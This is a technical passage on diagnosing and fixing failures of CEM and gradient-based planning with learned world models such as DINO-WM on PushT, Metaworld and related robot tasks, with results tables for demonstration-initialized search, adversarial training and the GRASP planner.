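Many experiments on PushT use DINO-WM, a world model that Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024. DINO-WM gets its latent states from DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on unlabeled images. The encoder stays fixed while a predictor learns from recordings of the task. CEM then searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal image.

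Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, built each PushT task from a 30-step segment of a recorded demonstration. They ran the recorded actions in the simulator and used the final image as the goal, so every task has a known solution of the same length as the planner's own plans. A plan consists of 60 numbers, two for each step. CEM tries 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total, and keeps the best ten after each round. The score of a plan is

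‖ẑ − z_goal‖² + 0.1 · ‖p̂ − p_goal‖²

where ẑ is the predicted final latent state of the image, p̂ is the model's representation of the pusher's own predicted final state, and z_goal and p_goal are the same quantities for the goal. A lower score is better. To succeed, the agent has to leave both the block and the pusher close to their goal positions.

### Scoring a known solution

When a plan fails, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the planner overlooked a good plan or ranked a bad one too highly. Jia and colleagues distinguish these cases by giving the known solution a score in the same way as the planner's own candidates:

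- In a *search failure*, the known solution scores better than every plan that the search tried. The planner would have chosen it if the search had come across it.
- In a *scoring failure*, at least one plan that the search tried scores as well as the known solution or better.

The planner with DINO-WM failed on 20 of 64 PushT tasks, and 17 of these were search failures. In one of them, the known solution scored 0.091, while the best recorded candidate scored 0.33.

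The researchers also recorded 900 of the 9,000 candidates for each task and executed all 900 in the simulator. Only three of the 20 failures had a successful candidate among those recorded, and these were the three scoring failures. Choosing better among the recorded candidates would therefore not have helped with the other 17.

The researchers didn't record every candidate plan, so the search may have tried better ones that they missed. But the result was similar on 96 new episodes, where they compared the known solution with all 9,000 candidates. Search failures made up 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM, a related model. They also made up 19 of 25 failures in Wall, a task where a point has to pass through a door to reach its goal.

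The same test gave the opposite result on Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, again with goals 30 steps away. The planner failed 67 of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and 85 with JEPA-WM, and none of these were search failures.

Either the distance to the goal image or the model's predictions could have caused the scoring failures. To find out which, Jia and colleagues executed several plans for each Metaworld task and calculated a second score from the image the arm actually reached. They then measured how well each score separated successes from failures using the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect separation gives 1, and a score unrelated to success gives 0.5.

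The distance to the goal distinguished success from failure with an AUROC of 0.94 when it was calculated from real outcomes and 0.54 when it was calculated from predicted ones. The distance was therefore a good measure of success, but the predictions were too inaccurate for it to be useful. In Singh's TwoRoom experiments, by contrast, the predictions were good enough but the distance was misleading.

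Predicted scores were even less reliable for comparing plans for the same task. In pairs of one successful and one failed plan, the score based on real outcomes ranked the success higher 98% of the time, while the score based on predictions did so only 25% of the time. The 25% is below chance because CEM had selected its plans for their good predicted scores. In one task, the model predicted that CEM's plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The plan had a predicted score of 0.79 and a real one of 1.67. The known solution did open the door, but its predicted score was worse, at 1.00.

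These labels have limits. A search failure shows that the planner would have chosen a particular good plan if the search had found it, but a larger search might still miss that plan. In a scoring failure, the search may also have missed other good plans.

### Why a search misses good plans

Suppose good plans make up 10⁻¹⁰ of the space of possible plans. If a planner draws 9,000 plans uniformly at random, the chance that at least one is good is about 9,000 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one in a million.

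CEM improves on this by narrowing the region it samples from. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round cuts the range of each of the 60 numbers by 10% and that all the good plans stay inside. Each round then shrinks the region to 0.9⁶⁰, or 0.18%, of its previous volume. After three rounds, good plans fill about 1.7% of the remaining region, so about five of the next 300 samples are good plans.

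This works only if the bad plans that score best are closer to good plans than the others are. The first 300 samples will almost certainly all be bad, and CEM uses the best ten to choose where to sample next. If those ten lead it to the wrong region, later rounds search that region more and more thoroughly. In Wall, CEM often stays on the near side, although a path through the door would score better. In one PushT episode, a variant of CEM with smoother random actions drove the pusher off the canvas, where the score hardly changes from plan to plan. Its best score improved only from 1.10 to 1.02 in 30 rounds, while ordinary CEM's improved from 1.13 to 0.11.

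### The optimizer's curse

Search can cause a scoring failure, because a planner tends to pick plans that the model scores too highly, as in the half-cheetah example with 2,500 plans. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

For N equally good plans whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the largest favorable error is about

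σ · √(2 ln N)

or 3.4σ for 300 plans and 4.3σ for 9,000. (The formula becomes exact only for extremely large N. The true averages are about 2.9σ and 3.8σ.)

Such errors do little harm if they are small compared with the real differences between plans, but on Metaworld they were too large. The known solution ends exactly at the goal, so its real score is zero, but its median predicted score was 0.58. CEM's best candidate had a median real score of 0.63 and a median predicted score of 0.32. In a typical task, the model therefore scored the known solution 0.58 worse than it was and CEM's candidate about 0.31 better. These errors add up to about 0.89, which is more than enough to reverse a real difference of 0.63.

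Searching less helps little because √(2 ln N) grows slowly. On 28 Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues cut the number of plans from 4,500 to 450, which lowers the formula's result only from 4.1σ to 3.5σ. With DINO-WM, successes fell from 13 to 9, and every failure was still a scoring failure.

The formula doesn't strictly apply to CEM, because real errors aren't independent and CEM draws new plans near earlier ones that scored well, which can lead it further into a region where the model's scores are too high. Jia and colleagues therefore tested predictions from the theory. One was that a larger search would improve real outcomes on PushT, but on Metaworld would mostly improve predicted outcomes.

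The results with DINO-WM agreed with this. Quadrupling the number of plans raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it improved the predicted score in 108 of 112 tasks, but the median real score got slightly worse, from 0.63 to 0.67, and successes fell from 45 to 43. The contrast was less clear with JEPA-WM. Successes rose from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Metaworld, though the second increase could be due to chance.

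The type of failure also depends on the model. Storing the weights of DINO-WM's predictor with only 6 bits each raised the share of failures on PushT that were scoring failures from 22% to 80%. Doubling both the distance to the goal and the length of the plans had a similar but smaller effect. Scoring failures then made up 13 of 25 failures, as one would expect if prediction errors grow over longer rollouts.

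### The same search with the true simulator

If a search misses good plans even when its predictions are accurate, a perfect model should not solve the problem. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMWM* by replacing LeWorldModel's predictor with the true simulator. They kept the encoder, the score and a CEM search of 30 rounds with 300 plans each.

On OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm has to move a block to a target, success rose from 66.2% to 76.8%. In TwoRoom, it fell from 87.7% to 85.5%. Each task had 600 episodes, so a fall this small could easily be due to chance. PushT was left out because of a problem with its simulated physics.

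Gao and colleagues recorded the CEM candidates at two points in each episode. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures on OGBench-Cube and 86 of the 87 in TwoRoom, no candidate at either point would have reached the goal. When some candidates would have reached it, the score almost always ranked one of them first.

This is strong evidence that more accurate predictions would not be enough for this planner. It is weaker evidence that the score is adequate, because the score also determines where CEM searches. A misleading distance in the early rounds could leave the final round without good candidates. Scoring a known solution, as Jia and colleagues did, shows whether the planner would have chosen a good plan if the search had found one.

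### Starting the search from demonstrations

One remedy for search failures is to begin with plans that have worked in similar situations. Jia and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Cut the recorded demonstrations into overlapping 30-step segments. PushT has 893,345 of them.
2. Find the 100 segments that best match the pusher's current position and velocity and those it should have at the end. The comparison ignores the block.
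3. Use the actions from these segments in place of 100 of the 300 random plans in CEM's first round, then continue as usual.

The search still tries 9,000 plans, so the method needs demonstrations but hardly any extra computation. MuZero's policy prior similarly directs a small search towards likely actions.

A better starting point may not be enough when the model misjudges plans. For such cases, the researchers tried a method without a world model, which averages the actions of the 30 best-matching segments and executes the result. The table compares both methods with plain CEM, using DINO-WM. RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen, but the DINO-WM used for it was trained on recordings of real robots. On Metaworld, plain CEM was tested on the original 112 tasks and the other two methods on 168 new ones.

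| Environment | Search failures with plain CEM | Success, plain CEM | Success, CEM started from demonstrations | Success, average of 30 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 29 of 34 | 65% | 83% | 46% |
| Wall | 19 of 25 | 61% | 92% | 5% |
| Metaworld | 0 of 67 | 40% | 60% | 76% |
| RoboCasa | 0 of 15 | 83% | 86% | 98% |

Starting CEM from demonstrations worked better where search failures were common, and averaging segments worked better where the model scored plans inaccurately. Averaging cancels some of the random differences between segments without relying on the model to choose one. On the new Metaworld tasks, at least one of the 30 segments would have succeeded in 95% of cases. But the segment the model ranked first succeeded in only 50%, compared with 45% for a segment chosen at random.

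Averaging demonstrations fails when the path has to be precise. In Wall, the demonstrations go through the door at different times, so their average tends to miss it.

Averaging also depends heavily on information about the goal to succeed on Metaworld. The search for matching segments uses the final position of the robot's hand, and success requires the hand to end there. When the search matched only the starting position, averaging solved 13 of the 168 tasks instead of 127. Most of averaging's advantage over CEM started from demonstrations came from placing the hand correctly, and its lead in placing the object was small enough to be due to chance. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations did about as well as averaging.

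RoboCasa is even weaker evidence, because executing the best-matching segment worked as well as averaging, and keeping the arm motionless solved 69 of the 90 tasks.

To check that the model, not the environment, determines which method is better, the researchers repeated the comparison on PushT with less precise weights. With DINO-WM at full precision, CEM initialized from demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new episodes, and averaging solved 53. With 4-bit weights, CEM solved only six, while averaging still solved 53 because it doesn't use the model.

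A rule that used the share of scoring failures picked the better method for each of ten combinations of model and precision. In total, its choices solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 530 for always averaging and 517 for always starting CEM from demonstrations. However, trying both methods on a few development tasks would have led to the same choices, so a practitioner doesn't need the diagnosis to choose between them, although it explains why one works better.

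Jia and colleagues also added the 100 demonstration segments to CEM's final candidates and used the model to select the best of them all. On PushT, this solved 16 more of the 96 episodes with DINO-WM (78 instead of 62) and 14 more with JEPA-WM (82 instead of 68), without losing any that plain CEM had solved. All 30 newly solved episodes had been search failures. On Metaworld, the change had almost no effect, because the model scored CEM's own candidates better than the demonstrations. The demonstrations also helped on PushT when the agent replanned after every five simulator steps, raising successes from 50 to 62 out of 65.

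Gao and colleagues' method, IMWM, finds the demonstration segment whose start and goal images best match the current ones and samples the first round of CEM plans around its actions. A separate network, trained on demonstrations, estimates how well a sequence of actions fits the start and the goal, and the planner adds this estimate to the usual score. The estimate's weight depends on how clearly the network rates the retrieved actions above random ones in a test before planning.

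| Task | World model alone | IMWM |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87.7% | 99.2% |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 94.7% |
| PushT | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) | 83.1% | 83.8% |

IMWM did better than ordinary CEM with the true simulator on both tasks where Gao and colleagues tested the simulator. But these gains come from all three parts together, so they don't show how much the better starting point contributes. On Reacher, the test switched off the extra network and the retrieval, which explains why the result hardly changed. IMWM tries the same number of plans per search as before, but it needs 3,000 recorded segments for each task and has to train the extra network.

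### Training the model for the planner

The most direct remedy for scoring failures is a more accurate model. Jia and colleagues continued training the predictors on six demonstrations at a time from RoboCasa's simulated kitchen, then tested each model on tasks from other demonstrations. Plain CEM's successes rose from 75 to 82 out of 90 with DINO-WM and from 80 to 84 with V-JEPA 2. For DINO-WM, the extra training took minutes.

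Demonstrations show what happens when someone acts sensibly, but a planner also considers many actions that no demonstrator would take. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tested two ways to prepare DINO-WM for such actions. They focused mainly on gradient search, which Dream-MPC uses. Gradient search tries far fewer plans than CEM, but it can get stuck where every small change makes the score worse.

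*Online world modeling* trains the model on what happens when the planner's own plans are carried out:

1. Take the start and end of a recorded demonstration as a start and a goal.
2. Let gradient search find a plan in the current model.
3. Execute the plan in the simulator and record the states it really leads to.
4. Add this recording to the training data, continue training the model, and repeat.

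*Adversarial world modeling* needs no simulator. For every recorded transition, it calculates which small changes to the latent state and the action would increase the prediction error most. It then trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite these changes:

min over θ of E[ max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

Here f_θ is the predictor with weights θ, z and a are the recorded latent state and action, z′ is the next latent state, and δ_z and δ_a are the changes, limited to a small range. The method approximates the worst changes with a single gradient step. This training makes predictions vary more smoothly with the actions, so gradient search is less likely to get stuck. It also simplifies the task by keeping z′ as the target, although a slightly different action would lead to a slightly different next state. Making the changes to the latent state too large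 can considerably reduce performance.

The table shows success rates with replanning on PushT, Wall and PointMaze, in which the agent steers a ball through a maze. Goals were 25 steps away.

| Model and search | PushT | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM, gradient search | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Online training, gradient search | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, gradient search | 92% | 94% | 94% |
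| Original DINO-WM, CEM | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| Online training, CEM | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Adversarial training, CEM | 92% | 98% | 94% |

Training the model on the planner's own plans made its predictions for such plans more accurate but did not improve gradient search on PushT. Adversarial training raised gradient search's success rate from 76% to 92%, matching CEM, and gradient search took only about a tenth of CEM's time. Each result comes from 50 episodes, so the gain is eight more successes.

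When CEM made a single plan without replanning, the effect of the training depended on the task. On PointMaze, the success rate fell from 90% to 62% with online training and to 88% with adversarial training. On Wall, the retrained models reached 54% and 30% respectively, but the comparison with the original model is uncertain because Parthasarathy and colleagues measured 32% for it, while its developers had reported 74%. On PushT, the success rate rose from 78% to 90% with online training and to 94% with adversarial training. Jia and colleagues found mostly search failures on PushT. Changing the model can also make good plans easier to find, because the model determines the scores that guide CEM from round to round.

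On PushT, online training used 6,000 additional simulator runs and four Nvidia B200 GPUs. Adversarial training used only existing recordings, about 20,000 of them, but needed eight GPUs. For the smaller data sets, one GPU was enough, and a pass through the data took 14 minutes for Wall and two hours for PointMaze. This training happens once, whereas gradient search saves time on every decision.

### Gradient search over longer plans with GRASP

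An ordinary gradient search has to trace the effect of the first action through every later prediction. Over 50 steps, this calculation can become unstable. The search may also settle on a plan that heads straight for the goal when the right plan starts with a detour. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems without retraining the model.

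Their planner, GRASP, optimizes the states along the way as well as the actions. At first, these states need not be reachable from one another. GRASP minimizes

Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_(t+1)‖² + γ Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − g‖²

where F is the world model, s_t and a_t are the planned state and action at step t, g is the goal, and γ is a positive constant (unrelated to the discount). The first sum measures how far the planned states are from what the model predicts. The second draws every prediction towards the goal. The search works as follows:

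1. Place the states near a straight line from the start to the goal in latent space, and set all actions to zero.
2. Adjust all states and actions to reduce the two sums. The model can evaluate every step at the same time, because each one starts from its own planned state.
3. Add random noise to the states, which helps the search leave a bad route such as a straight line through a wall.
4. After every 100 adjustments, roll out the actions in the usual way from the true starting state and refine them with ordinary gradient search.

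Psenka and colleagues found that tiny, meaningless changes to a latent state could make the model predict an immediate arrival at the goal from far away. To prevent this kind of model exploitation, GRASP ignores the gradient of a prediction with respect to its input state. Restoring this gradient lowered success on PushT with 40-step plans from 59.0% to 46.6%. Removing the noise instead lowered it to 54.8%, and removing the ordinary rollouts in the last step lowered it to 1.6%.

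The next table compares the methods on PushT with 500 trials per plan length. The times are medians for successful trials.

| Steps in the plan | CEM | Ordinary gradient search | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 76.0% (24 s) | 69.0% (25 s) | 75.2% (9 s) |
| 40 | 61.4% (35 s) | 51.0% (18 s) | 59.0% (9 s) |
| 50 | 30.2% (96 s) | 37.6% (76 s) | 43.4% (15 s) |
| 60 | 7.2% (83 s) | 16.4% (147 s) | 26.2% (49 s) |
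| 80 | 2.8% (132 s) | 6.4% (161 s) | 10.4% (59 s) |

With 30 or 40 steps, GRASP was faster than CEM but no more successful. It succeeded more often from 50 steps onward, but even GRASP solved only about one task in ten with 80 steps. GRASP needs no extra data or training, so it could also plan with an adversarially trained model.

In these tests, a plan counts as successful if the learned model predicts that it reaches the goal, so a plan that exploits a model error would also count. The results show that GRASP finds better-scoring plans when the plans are long. But on a task like those in Metaworld, where the model often overrates bad plans, finding better-scoring plans could raise the predicted success rate without moving more objects to their goals.
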